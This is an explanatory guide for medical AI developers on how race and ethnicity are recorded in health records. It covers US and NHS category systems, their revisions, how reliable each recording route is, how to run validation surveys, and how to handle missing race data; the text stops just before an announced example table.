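# Racial data in health AI: what to verify before training

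## What the race field in a health record means

Hospitals and clinics keep an electronic health record (EHR) for every patient, and developers of medical AI get much of their training data from these records. For example, a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year learns from past patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows. Along with diagnoses, blood tests and prescriptions, the record has a field for race. The entry in that field is the patient's race label, the racial or ethnic category listed for that person. Developers use race labels to check whether a model works as well for Black patients as for White patients, and some models also use the label as an input.

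The race field in a health record holds somebody's answer to a question on a form. No document can settle a person's race the way a birth certificate can settle a date of birth. The form offers a short list of possible answers, which governments write and revise every few decades. The first step in checking a race label is therefore to find out which list it came from, before asking whether it is correct.

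### Race, ethnicity and ancestry

Race is a category into which a society sorts people, mostly by appearance and supposed descent. Ethnicity refers to shared culture, language or national origin. Genetic ancestry refers to the populations a person's ancestors belonged to, which a laboratory can estimate from DNA. A woman from Santo Domingo who lives in New York may call herself Black and Dominican, and have West African, Spanish and Taíno ancestors in unknown proportions. Her health record will normally contain some information about her race and ethnicity but none about her genetic ancestry.

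Martin Were and colleagues (2025), in *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, treat race as a social construct with no biological basis and warn developers against using it as a stand-in for genetic variation. Race does not map onto discrete genetic categories, so a difference that a model finds between races is not, on its own, evidence of a biological difference. Where ancestry or other biological data exist, they suggest adding them to models that might otherwise rely on race. For example, if a drug's effect depends on a gene variant, the variant is the useful data to include.

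In the United States, the list of categories comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that coordinates federal statistics. Its Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 (SPD 15) sets the minimum categories that federal agencies must use when they collect data on race. *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), which contains the current version, describes the categories as "socio-political constructs" and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically.

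The directive's history supports that description. OMB wrote the first version in 1977, largely because agencies had to enforce new civil rights laws and OMB wanted their data on race to be comparable. For the latest revision, it considered surveys, interviews and more than 20,000 public comments, and a central concern was whether people recognised themselves in the options.

One of those surveys shows how much people's answers depend on the options offered. In 2015 the Census Bureau tested several versions of the race question on a sample of 1.2 million housing units, and only some versions included the category "Middle Eastern or North African". OMB reports that 90.8% of Armenian respondents chose White when the form lacked that category. When the form had it, 79.0% chose White and 12.6% chose Middle Eastern or North African. Among Sudanese respondents, the share choosing Black was 98.4%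 without the category and 87.2% with it. Somali respondents, whom many commenters had wanted the new category to include, did not choose it.

### The 1997 categories and the 2024 revision

The 1977 directive had four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and a separate choice between Hispanic origin and not of Hispanic origin. It assigned people of mixed background to the category that best matched how their community saw them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the 1997 revision made self-identification the preferred method and split the Asian and Pacific Islander category in two. Most American health records still use the resulting list of five races (White, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, Black or African American, and American Indian or Alaska Native),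 with a separate question about whether the person is Hispanic or Latino. People may choose more than one race.

Asking about race and Hispanic ethnicity in separate questions worked badly for Hispanic respondents. According to OMB, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino in the 2020 census, over 23 million people, either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone. Many of them consider Hispanic their race and find no listed option that fits. The law requires the "Some Other Race" option only on the census and one related survey, and other federal forms are generally not allowed to offer it.

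The 2024 revision therefore uses a single question, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", and lets people select all answers that apply. Hispanic or Latino is now one of seven equal categories, alongside the five races from the 1997 list and a new category, Middle Eastern or North African, which covers people the 1997 definition included under White. Selecting one category is a complete answer, so a patient who selects only Hispanic or Latino no longer leaves a question unanswered. By default, agencies must also collect finer detail, such as Filipino or Haitian.

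Some commenters objected that a single combined question would hide Afro-Latino people, who might tick only Hispanic. The evidence is mixed. The large 2015 test found no significant difference in the estimated Afro-Latino population between the two designs. But in a set of interviews, about half of the Afro-Latino participants ticked only Hispanic on the combined question, although they had ticked both Hispanic and Black when they signed up. The 2015 test is much stronger evidence on national totals. The interviews still matter for a hospital, because a Black Latina patient who ticks only Hispanic is left out of any check of how a model performs on Black patients.

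Because patients can tick several boxes, the size of a category also depends on how the analyst counts. Suppose 100 patients tick American Indian or Alaska Native, and 60 of them tick something else as well. OMB describes three ways of presenting such answers:

- Count everyone who ticked the box, "alone or in combination". The category has 100 patients, and the percentages across all categories add up to more than 100.
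- Count each common combination separately. The category has 40 patients, and "American Indian or Alaska Native and White" gets its own row.
- Put everyone with more than one answer into a single multiracial group. The category again has 40 patients, and the other 60 can no longer be told apart from people of any other mixed background.

OMB warns that the last method may move more than half of the people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, or as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, out of those categories. It tells agencies to use that method only alongside one of the others.

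### When the new categories reach health records

The revised directive took effect on March 28, 2024 for new data collections, and agencies originally had until March 28, 2029 to convert existing ones. In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) moved that deadline to September 28, 2029 and gave agencies six more months, until March 28, 2026, to submit their plans for the change. In March 2026 OMB postponed the plans by another year, to March 28, 2027, but did not change the September 2029 deadline. The old March 2029 deadline still circulates, and the Congressional Research Service published it in April 2026.

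Agencies may not meet the deadline. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that some have begun to back away from adopting the new standard. Wang's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census that would reshape voting maps* (2026) describes a proposal to stop asking about race in the census.

Hospital software is further behind. The federal regulation on certified health record software, as published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its rules), still cites the October 30, 1997 version of SPD 15. So does *United States Core Data for Interoperability Version 7*, the national list of data that health systems should be able to exchange. ONC, the federal health IT office, published that version in July 2026 with race and ethnicity as separate fields. ONC says it plans to move to the updated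 directive in a future version, and it aims to release the next draft in January 2027.

ONC's *§170.315(a)(5) Patient demographics and observations* requires certified software to let staff enter each of a patient's races and ethnicities using a detailed code set from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or note that the patient declined to answer. The software must then group the detailed codes into the OMB categories. Under the 1997 list, this grouping puts a patient who identifies as Lebanese in the White category.

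For the next few years, a developer who pools data from several American institutions may find both designs in one file. Some of the differences cannot be reconciled. No one can identify the Middle Eastern patients whom a hospital recorded only as White, or tell which of the 1997 races a patient would have chosen if the only answer on file is Hispanic.

### Why the codes do not travel

Were and colleagues call it a common misconception that racial categories mean the same thing in every country. England is a useful comparison because it shares a language and several category names with the United States. Its National Health Service (NHS) records one "ethnic category" per patient, usually from a list of 16 that dates from the 2001 census. According to NHS England's *Ethnicity Recording Improvement Plan*, some national data collections use the 2021 census list instead, and a revised standard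 is in preparation.

American developers are most likely to misread the category "Asian". The Strategy Unit (2026), an NHS analysis team, reproduces a code list in which the Asian codes are Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and "any other Asian background", while Chinese patients have a code under "Other Ethnic Groups". OpenSAFELY's *ethnicity (SNOMED)*, a code list for research on English patient records, also has a broad group for "Chinese or Other Ethnic Groups". SPD 15, by contrast, lists Chinese first among its examples of Asian. A developer who trains a model on American records and then checks its performance on "Asian" patients in England would be comparing two different populations under one name.

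| How the patient identifies | United States, 1997 list | United States, 2024 list | England, 2001 census codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Asian; not Hispanic | Asian | Other Ethnic Groups: Chinese |
| Pakistani | Asian; not Hispanic | Asian | Asian or Asian British: Pakistani |
| Lebanese | White; not Hispanic | Middle Eastern or North African | No specific code; one of the "any other" categories |
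| Mexican | Hispanic, plus a race that many leave blank | Hispanic or Latino | No specific code; one of the "any other" categories |
| White and Black African | White and Black, both ticked; not Hispanic | White and Black, both ticked | Mixed: White and Black African |

### What a model does with a race label

Developers can use a race label as a model input, to group patients when testing a model, or to decide which patients the training data should include. An error in the label causes different problems in each case.

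When race is an input, the model uses the label to compute its answer. The best-known example predates modern AI. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from a blood test and a formula, and for many years the formula included a correction for Black patients. Two people of the same age and sex with identical test results got different estimates if only one was recorded as Black. Were and colleagues note that the correction overestimated kidney function in Black patients and so delayed their diagnosis and referral to specialists. They also describe a calculator for the chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean, which predicted a lower chance for Black and Hispanic women and so discouraged them from attempting labour. If a model uses race as an input, a wrong label changes that patient's result. Whether race should ever be an input is a separate dispute.

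The subgroup audit is a comparison of a model's performance across racial groups, and here the model itself need not contain race at all. The developer takes patients whose outcomes are known, sorts them by race label and computes the same measure for each group. For a model that predicts death within a year, a natural measure is:

share of deaths caught = patients who died and whom the model flagged ÷ all patients who died

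If the model flagged 800 of the 1,000 White patients who died and 65 of the 100 Black patients who died, it caught 80% of deaths in the first group and 65% in the second, a gap of 15 percentage points. A wrong race label doesn't change any individual prediction, but it puts a patient in the wrong group, and in the smaller group each such error shifts the result by about a percentage point. Removing race from a model's inputs does not remove the need for good race data, because no one can compute the gap without race labels.

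Finally, developers use race labels to decide how much each group should count in training. They can sample more patients from a small group or give its members more weight. The usual weight for a group is its share of the target population divided by its share of the data. If American Indian patients make up 6% of the people a hospital serves but 2% of the training file, each gets a weight of 0.06 ÷ 0.02 = 3, and everyone else gets 0.94 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.96. In a file of 10,000 patients, the 200 American Indian patients would count as 600. Were and colleagues point out that this takes few resources but adds no new information, and that the model may overfit by learning the quirks of those 200 people as if they were general patterns. Any patient whom staff wrongly listed as American Indian also counts three times.

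### Three meanings of "label"

In machine learning, "label" can refer to a patient's recorded race, but it usually means the outcome label, the recorded value that the model learns to predict, such as a diagnosis or a death. Either label can be wrong when the other is right. A file may record every patient's race correctly and still produce a misleading model because its outcome label is a poor measure of what the developer cares about. Were and colleagues cite the use of medical costs to measure how much care a patient needs. If one group has less access to care, less money is spent on its members than on equally sick people in other groups, and a model that predicts cost will rate its members as healthier.

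A dataset "nutrition label" describes a whole dataset in a standard format, like the label on packaged food. It shows what the dataset contains, how the values are distributed, what is missing and how the data compare with a trusted reference. Were and colleagues want the label's sections on race to describe each racial group in the data.

### The checks that Were and colleagues propose

Were and colleagues follow a health model through six steps, from its purpose to its deployment. For the data step, they list five things to consider: the reliability of the source, representativeness, labelling, pre-processing, and provenance and lineage. Their paper is a perspective article, so the list rests on expert judgement and other people's studies. A table describes each check in one sentence, without a procedure. For instance, they tell a developer to determine how reliable a source of racial data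 is, but not what to measure or what result would count as a failure. The following sections supply the procedures.

The reliability of a race label depends on its source, which may be the patient, a front-desk clerk, or software that inferred it from a surname. Were and colleagues report that race data in American administrative databases are more often wrong for non-White patients, so the errors tend to affect the groups that an audit is meant to protect. Checking representativeness means finding out whether each relevant category has enough patients to train the model and, if not, whether the developer could feasibly collect more.

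The request that developers "evaluate the degree to which the race-based data were appropriately labeled" is the hardest to act on, because it could refer to the race labels, the outcome labels of patients in each racial group, or both. Checking a race label requires comparing it with what the patient would say, whereas checking an outcome label requires comparing it with what happened to the patient and then seeing whether errors are more common in some groups than in others.

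Pre-processing covers the changes a developer makes to the data before training. Were and colleagues describe six pre-processing techniques for reducing racial bias and do not think any one of them is best in all cases. One is to drop race, and another is to add information such as income or language. The other four are reweighting groups, adjusting variables so that they differ less between groups, transforming the data to obscure race, and generating synthetic patients of a given race. These four rely on the existing race labels being correct, so if a developer applies them before checking the labels, any labeling errors will affect the adjusted data.

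Provenance is who recorded a value, how, when and under what permission. Lineage is the sequence of changes made to that value since. The Lebanese patient wrote her own answer on a form at the registration desk, a clerk typed it in, and the hospital's software later grouped it into the 1997 categories. The provenance of her race label is good because she reported it herself. But only the lineage shows why she is listed as "White" in the training file, and without it a developer has no way to tell her apart from a patient whose family came from Poland.

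## How race is recorded and how reliable each source is

A race label usually enters a health record in one of five ways. The patient fills in a form on paper or a tablet, the patient answers a clerk, a parent answers for a child, a staff member guesses, or software copies the label from an insurer or an older record. The entry looks the same in every case, so a developer who finds "Asian" in a training file normally cannot tell whether the patient chose it or a clerk inferred it from a surname.

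A few systems record how they obtained a patient's race. Since 2003, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the US military, has stored race as a code that also shows whether staff obtained it from the patient, by observation, or from a proxy such as a relative. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* (Sohn, Zhang and colleagues, 2006) gives the example "AP", which means Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander according to a proxy. If a file has such codes, the developer can count the labels obtained each way. If it doesn't, the developer has to look for signs of each method in the data.

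### What goes wrong on each route

When patients record their own race on a form, staff don't have to guess it. The remaining errors come from the list of options, skipped questions and typing mistakes. *Accuracy of data entry of patient race/ethnicity/ancestry and preferred spoken language* describes a 2009 audit at a large outpatient organisation in Northern California that compared patients' written answers with what staff had typed. Depending on the question, 92% to 97% of the entries were correct. Any hospital that keeps its paper forms can repeat this check on a few hundred of them.

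A tablet that writes straight to the record removes the typing step and may also reduce blanks. *Recommendations to improve race identification in health records* (Chow, Senthinathan and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study of more than 7,000 patients at the VA in San Diego, in which race was missing less often from electronic screening forms that patients completed themselves than from the standard records.

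Clerks can only record a patient's own answer about race if they ask for it. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, report that many clerks find the question awkward. In one study they cite, 28% of patients were uncomfortable answering it. Badly named fields add to the problem. Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, found that two field names confused staff and families at a children's hospital in Kansas City. "Ethnicity" covered only whether a patient was Hispanic, and "Nationality" was meant for ethnic background.

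Errors at the registration desk tend to put too many patients in "Other" and record too few with more than one race. Magaña López, Bevans and colleagues (2016), in *Discrepancies in Race and Ethnicity Documentation*, compared what 280 patients at the National Institutes of Health told researchers with what admission clerks had entered. The clerks had nearly always recorded Hispanic ethnicity correctly. But of the 110 Hispanic patients, 55 described their race as White, while the clerks had entered White for only 7 and "Other" or an unknown race for 103. A developer who deleted those 103 rows as uninformative would have removed almost every Hispanic patient. Comparing the share of "Other" between clinics, or between registration desks in one hospital, can show where these errors occur.

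Parents know their children's backgrounds, but staff may record a child's race as that of whichever parent is present. *Health plan administrative records versus birth certificate records* compared a large health plan's race data for children with their birth certificates. The two main causes of disagreement were blank entries and multiracial children whom the plan had classified from one parent alone. Without those two problems, the share of children with the correct race would have risen from 66.4% to 95.7%. To check a maternity file for labels copied from a parent, a developer can link babies to their mothers. If nearly every baby has the same label as the mother, the software or the staff are probably copying it.

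Staff who judge race by appearance or surname make the most mistakes with groups that are easily confused with another. If a patient's recorded race changes from visit to visit, staff may be guessing. Self-reported entries rarely conflict. In the VA's 2004 data, only 5,203 veterans had conflicting self-reported entries, compared with 1.9 million who had usable ones. Frequent conflicts therefore suggest that someone other than the patient is answering, but a lack of conflicts is weak evidence of self-reporting if software copies the first answer into later records. Other fields can also reveal a wrong guess. For example, a patient recorded as American Indian who needs a Hindi interpreter probably has family from India.

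When a race label is copied between records, its errors are copied too, but its original source is no longer shown. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, collects race in home-care assessments. Jarrín, Nyandege and colleagues (2020) treated that field as self-report and used it as the standard for judging other Medicare data on 4.2 million people. Martino, Elliott and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Race-And-Ethnicity Data*, later compared the same field with survey answers from 304,804 people. The field was far more accurate than Medicare's existing records for several groups, but the pattern of inconsistent entries suggested that care staff had filled in some answers by observation. Martino and colleagues want every record to show the source of its race label. Until then, entry dates can help identify the source. Thousands of labels with the same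 timestamp suggest a bulk import, and a label older than the hospital's current form was collected with a different question.

### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Researchers measure the accuracy of race labels by asking people directly and treating their answers as correct. Three measures are common:

- **Sensitivity** = people who identify with a category and whom the record places in it ÷ all people who identify with it
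- **Specificity** = people who do not identify with a category and whom the record leaves out of it ÷ all people who do not identify with it
- **Positive predictive value (PPV)** = people who identify with a category and whom the record places in it ÷ all people whom the record places in it

PPV and sensitivity were far apart in the VA data. Sohn and colleagues counted 13,025 veterans who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander. Staff had recorded 5,291 veterans as such, 4,592 of whom identified that way themselves. The PPV is 4,592 ÷ 5,291, or 87%, so most of the labels were right. The sensitivity is 4,592 ÷ 13,025, or 35%, because staff had listed nearly two-thirds of the group as something else, usually White. Specificity was above 99.9%, but that is close to meaningless here because nearly a million veterans were not Asian or Pacific Islander, and staff were unlikely to have put a large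 share of them in such a small category.

PPV also depends on how common a group is, so a figure from one hospital may not hold at another. Klinger, Carlini and colleagues surveyed 569 smokers at 13 primary care clinics for *Accuracy of race, ethnicity, and language preference in an electronic health record* (2015). Of these patients, 27.0% said they were Black, but the record listed only 20.4% as Black. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (Hudson, van Staden and colleagues, 2026) gives the study's sensitivity as 70.9% and its specificity as 98.8%, which imply a PPV of about 96%. In a clinic where only 2% of patients were Black, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 55%, so nearly half of the patients recorded as Black would be of other races.

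Comparing group totals is not a substitute for any of these measures, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. VA staff had recorded 177,254 veterans as Black, and 177,541 identified as Black, a difference of 287. But more than 10,000 of the veterans recorded as Black did not identify as Black, and more than 10,000 who did identify as Black were not recorded that way.

### What happens when researchers ask the patients

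The VA study is the largest direct comparison of staff observation with self-report. Sohn and colleagues compared the answers 966,152 veterans gave in 2004 with what staff had recorded between 1997 and 2002, and 95% matched. But 94% of those veterans were non-Hispanic White or Black, so the overall figure is weak evidence about anyone else. The comparison also left out the people whose labels are most often wrong: 7,347 multiracial veterans and 14,430 Hispanic veterans whose answers did not fit the old categories.

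*Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison for children. At three health systems in Michigan, 4,333 parents filled in a form with the same options as their system's software. The form and the record matched exactly for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the system. The match rates rose to between 79% and 88% when the researchers counted each multiracial child under a single minority category and merged the detailed categories into five or six broad ones.

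Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, then PPV. The Michigan figures for race are based on the looser rule.

| Category | VA | Michigan A | Michigan B | Michigan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 98% / 97% | 96% / 91% | 87% / 96% | 77% / 80% |
| Black | 94% / 94% | 90% / 98% | 71% / 97% | 91% / 97% |
| Asian (VA: with Pacific Islander) | 35% / 87% | 79% / 98% | 52% / 94% | 44% / 79% |
| American Indian (Michigan: with Pacific Islander) | 32% / 48% | 32% / 73% | 24% / 73% | too few |
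| Middle Eastern | no such category | 16% / 80% | no such category | 56% / 83% |
| Hispanic | 86% / 78% | 81% / 93% | 79% / 94% | 33% / 68% |

In Michigan, a label of "Black" was almost always right, but many Black children did not have it. At system B, parents identified 265 children as Black, but only 188 of them were recorded as Black. Of the other 77, 38 were recorded as "Other" and 16 as White, and 22 had no recorded race. Most of these children would drop out of a subgroup audit rather than be counted as White. The label "Other" was often wrong. Across the three systems, only 24% to 36% of the children with that label had parents who chose it.

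The Middle Eastern row shows a risk with the 2024 federal categories. System A's software already offered "Middle Eastern or North African", but of the 51 children whose parents chose it, the record listed 8 as Middle Eastern and 33 as White. Adding a category to the software does not help much if staff don't use it or never ask earlier patients again.

Freed and colleagues conclude that longer lists of options lead to more errors. That is plausible for exact matches, since a long list, such as system C's 49 races, makes it easier to choose a similar but wrong option. But under the looser rule, system B had the lowest match rate, 79%, with only six options. Three systems with different patients and different amounts of missing data are too few to establish whether longer lists lead to more errors.

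Records are especially unreliable for people of more than one race. For *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* (2023), Gutman, Lion and colleagues surveyed 206 parents in a children's emergency department in Florida. The record was wrong for 56 children, or 27%, including all 15 non-Hispanic multiracial children. Nine of the 15 were Black and White. Staff had recorded three of these nine as Black, three as White, and three as "Other" or without a race. An audit based on that department's records would have counted some similar children as Black and others as White, and left some out.

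The sample is small, but other hospitals have the same problem. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* (Proumen, Connolly and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 117 inpatients in central New York. Health records listed the wrong race for 13% of them, including all eight multiracial patients. The software in both hospitals let staff select more than one race.

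Some of the mismatches in these studies come from the survey question. Gutman and colleagues let parents answer "Hispanic" alone, but the hospital's software also required a race, so all 16 children whose parents gave that answer counted as misrecorded. At the Kansas City hospital, Cowden and colleagues surveyed the families of 561 children and asked whether any other words described the child's heritage. About 27% of the children had more than one identity in the survey, compared with 12% in the record. Families named American Indian ancestry or identity for 42 children, always with another identity, and the record listed it for 6. A registration form without that prompt for other words would not produce the same answers even if staff used it perfectly, so the record's 35% sensitivity for multiracial children reflects the form as well as the staff.

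The highest error rate in this literature comes from *Challenges with quality of race and ethnicity data in observational databases* (Polubriaginof, Ryan and colleagues, 2019). In a New York City health system, 66% of patients who recorded their own race and ethnicity gave information that differed from their health record. Race or ethnicity was unknown for 57% of 2.4 million patients there, so many of the mismatches were probably blanks, which a developer can see, rather than wrong labels. Encouragingly, 86% of the patients gave a usable answer when they could record their own race and ethnicity.

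A 2023 systematic review by Johnson and colleagues suggests that these patterns are general. According to Tsalidis and colleagues, it covered 56 datasets and found the worst inaccuracies among people who were not White. Hudson and colleagues add that health records were less complete and less accurate than disease registries, and that misclassification was most common among Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander patients.

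An average from the literature is not a substitute for a hospital's own error rate. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* found wide differences between hospitals in Florida and advises them against using statewide figures to judge their own data. All of these comparisons took place in the United States, and applying their figures to English records would be even riskier. A developer working with NHS data therefore needs a survey of NHS patients that uses NHS codes.

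### Is self-report the right standard?

All these studies treat the patient's answer as the truth. Sohn and colleagues call self-reported race "accurate by definition", on the grounds that race is a social construct. Using self-reported race also lets a hospital compare its patients with the local population, because the census relies on people's own answers too. But the argument for relying on self-report is weaker in some cases than in others.

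People sometimes change the race they report. Agadjanian, as summarised by Hudson and colleagues, used five surveys that asked the same American adults about their race several years apart. The share who changed their answer was about 4% among both White and Black respondents, 12% among Asian respondents, 20% among Hispanic respondents and 52% among people who had first said they were of mixed race.

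*The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* reports that 23% of people in the "Caribbean" and "African" groups switched category between the 1991 and 2001 UK censuses, while White respondents kept theirs. Simpson, Jivraj and Warren (2016), in *The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011*, followed individuals from one census to the next and found that instability doubled in the following decade. Some of it came from new question wording, recording errors and people answering for one another. They attribute much more of the rest to people who do not fit neatly into any of the options, and so may tick a different one each time, than to lasting changes of identity.

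People's answers about their race can change over time, and a hospital's records can hardly match those answers better than the answers match each other. In *Consistency in Self-Reported Race-and-Ethnicity Over Time*, Haas, Martino and colleagues compared the answers that people on Medicare gave two years apart. The C-statistic (1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is no better than chance) was 0.95 to 0.97 for the four largest groups, 0.83 for American Indian and Alaska Native respondents, and 0.72 for those in a single "Multiracial" category. Consistency improved when each race was treated as a separate yes-or-no question, which is a good reason to store the data that way. A hospital should also keep old answers with their dates, because overwriting them changes who belongs to each group in past audits.

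A newborn cannot report their own race, so the parents' answer is the best available, though it may depend on which parent gives it. Cowden and colleagues found only two disagreements among 132 children with more than one caregiver present, but the caregivers answered in the same room, which probably increased agreement. When teenage patients at the hospital answered for themselves, 18 of 96 gave an answer that differed from their caregiver's. Often one answer was just more specific, for example "Mexican" instead of "Hispanic". A parent's answer is therefore a reasonable placeholder, and hospitals should ask again once the child is old enough. The mother's race belongs in a separate field. It matters for a model that predicts complications of childbirth, because she is the person staff treated.

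The hardest case is a patient whose self-identified race differs from how other people see them. In *Race, Ethnicity and Ancestry in Unrelated Transplant Matching*, most people who reported several races said that others usually see them as White. Suppose a woman identifies as American Indian and White, but an emergency doctor assumes she is White and gives her pain relief promptly. If American Indian patients generally wait longer because of how doctors see them, counting her as American Indian will make the gap in waiting times look smaller than it is. To study that kind of discrimination, researchers need to know how staff perceived the patient.

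In the VA's old labels, staff had recorded 58% of American Indian veterans as White. That is a serious error for counting American Indian veterans, but it is also evidence of how staff saw them. The evidence is weak, since a registration clerk may not see a patient as a doctor does. It is better to ask patients how others usually classify them and store the answer separately.

| Purpose | Label to use |
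|---|---|
| Comparing patients with the local population | Self-report, with the same options as the census |
| Subgroup audit | Self-report from around the time of the care |
| Studying how staff treat patients | Perceived race, in its own field |
| Childbirth model | The mother's self-report |
| Child's own record | A parent's answer until the child can give one |
| Model with race as an input | A label from the same source in training and in use |

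In the last row, using the same source in training and in the hospital matters more than using the best source. If a developer trains a model on self-reported labels and a hospital then gives it clerks' guesses, the model will apply what it learned about one group of people to a different group.

### How to run a validation survey

A validation survey asks a sample of patients for their race and compares the answers with the record. The studies above have sampling weaknesses to avoid. Freed, Cowden and Gutman and their colleagues all surveyed whoever was in the clinic. Proumen and colleagues selected patients by record number, which is better, but could not survey 124 of the 241 they selected, mostly because patients or surveyors were unavailable. Patients who are too ill to be surveyed may also have been too ill to tell a clerk their race, so a survey that misses them could overstate the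 record's accuracy.

The developer should therefore draw patients at random from the training file, separately for each recorded category, including "Other" and "Unknown", and keep trying to reach them. Patients should answer in writing, in their own language, and without seeing the current entry. To test the staff, the survey should offer the same options as the record, but testing the form itself requires a more open question, like the one in Kansas City.

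The number of answers needed to estimate PPV comes from a standard formula:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected PPV, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With an expected PPV of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or about 139 people in each recorded category. If 70% of patients respond, the developer has to invite 199. A small category needs fewer answers because the survey covers much of it. For example, 83 answers are enough if only 200 patients in the file have a given label. Less accurate labels need a larger sample. PPV was 48% for American Indian veterans, so a margin of 5 points would require about 385 answers.

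Surveying only the patients recorded in a category cannot show who is missing from it. A developer who contacted only the veterans recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander would find that 87% of the labels were right, but would not learn that most Asian or Pacific Islander veterans were elsewhere in the file. To estimate sensitivity, the developer must also survey people from every other recorded category and scale the results to each category's full size.

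Suppose a hospital has 20,000 patients and wants to know how well its records identify Asian patients:

| Recorded category | Patients in file | Surveyed | Identify as Asian | Estimated Asian patients in file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 400 | 140 | 126 | 360 |
| White | 14,000 | 1,400 | 14 | 140 |
| Black | 3,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Other or unknown | 2,600 | 260 | 26 | 260 |

The PPV is 126 ÷ 140, or 90%. The file contains an estimated 760 Asian patients, of whom 360 are recorded as Asian, so the sensitivity is 360 ÷ 760, or 47%. Calculating sensitivity from the raw survey answers would have given 126 ÷ 166, or 76%, which is far too high because the survey reached a much larger share of the patients recorded as Asian than of anyone else.

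The White category needs a large sample because even a low error rate in a large group can misclassify many patients. If the hospital had surveyed only 140 of its White patients, each would have represented 100 people. The estimated sensitivity for the Asian category would have been 58% if the survey had found no Asian patients among them, and 44% if it had found two. The developer should report a margin of error for sensitivity as well as for PPV, and spend any spare budget on the largest categories and on "Other or unknown".

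Asking some patients again a few months later can also help, by showing how often their answers change. If a tenth of them answer differently the second time, part of the mismatch between the survey and the record comes from patients answering the same question inconsistently, and retraining the clerks will not remove it.

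## Missing race data and race filled in by estimation

Many patients have no recorded race. In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) found that race was unknown for 4.3 million of the 7.1 million patients in Columbia University's medical records, or 60%. At Cedars-Sinai, a large hospital group in Los Angeles, the share was 36%. A developer can exclude these patients, wait for them to report their race, or estimate it from other information. The least harmful choice depends partly on why the information is missing.

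### Five reasons for an empty field

| What happened | Example | Can the developer still get an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked | An ambulance brings in an unconscious patient | Yes, at a later visit |
| The patient declined | A patient reads the question and refuses to answer | Only if the patient has a change of mind |
| Nobody knew | A neighbour registers the patient | Yes, from the patient |
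| The answer did not transfer | A laboratory sends results without registration details | Yes, from the original system |
| No option fitted | A patient ticks "Hispanic" and finds no suitable race | Partly, from the ethnicity field |

If software stores every reason for missing race data as the same blank, the developer can't tell the reasons apart. Some datasets keep part of this information. MIMIC-III, a widely used research dataset of intensive care stays, has separate codes for "unable to obtain", "patient declined to answer" and "unknown/not specified". *See Me, Believe Me* (2024), an analysis of unfair wording in doctors' notes, excluded all three groups, along with patients listed as "other" and multiracial patients, even though the multiracial patients had a race on file.

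### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians classify missing data by what makes a blank more likely:

- **Missing completely at random:** every patient has the same chance of a blank.
- **Missing at random:** the chance depends only on things the file records, such as the clinic.
- **Missing not at random:** the chance depends on the missing value itself, even among patients who are alike in everything the file records.

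Suppose two clinics have 1,000 patients each. The East clinic records race for 90% of them and the West clinic for 50%. If blanks are equally common in every racial group within each clinic, race is missing at random. The developer can then correct for the blanks by counting each West patient with a recorded race as 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, people and each such East patient as 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11.

Suppose West's form is only in English, and 70% of its Asian patients skip the race question, compared with 30% of its White patients. Race is now missing not at random, and counting each labelled West patient twice still undercounts Asian patients. But if the file also records each patient's language, and language fully explains who skips the question, race is missing at random again. The developer can then weight by clinic and language together.

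Health records alone cannot show which of these situations applies, because the developer would need to know the missing races. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, addressed this by linking the records of 5.86 million American primary care patients to census answers. The health records lacked a race for 17.7% of the patients whom the census listed as White, 35.2% of Asian patients and 39.1% of Pacific Islander patients. Race was clearly not missing completely at random. It may still have been missing at random, because practices with more non-White patients also had more records without a race, so some of the difference may come from where people go for care.

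The census answers also changed the measured health gaps. Type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common among Pacific Islander patients than among White patients when race came from health records, and 5.5 points more common when it came from the census. Filling in blanks accounted for part of the change. White patients with no race on file had a diabetes rate of only 7.1%, so adding them lowered the White rate from 12.4% to 11.5%. But most of the change came from correcting wrong labels. The Pacific Islander rate rose from 13.7% to 17.0%, even though Pacific Islander patients with no race on file had a rate of only 13.0%.

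Ouyang and colleagues also found that practices with few missing race entries recorded race no more accurately than the others, so a nearly complete race field is not evidence that the labels are right.

### How to look for a pattern

Even without census data, a developer can check whether blanks are more common in some parts of a file. The missing share of any group is the number of its patients with no usable race label, divided by all its patients. The developer should calculate it at least by site, year, ethnicity and outcome. Here is an invented file of 12,000 patients for a model that predicts death within a year:

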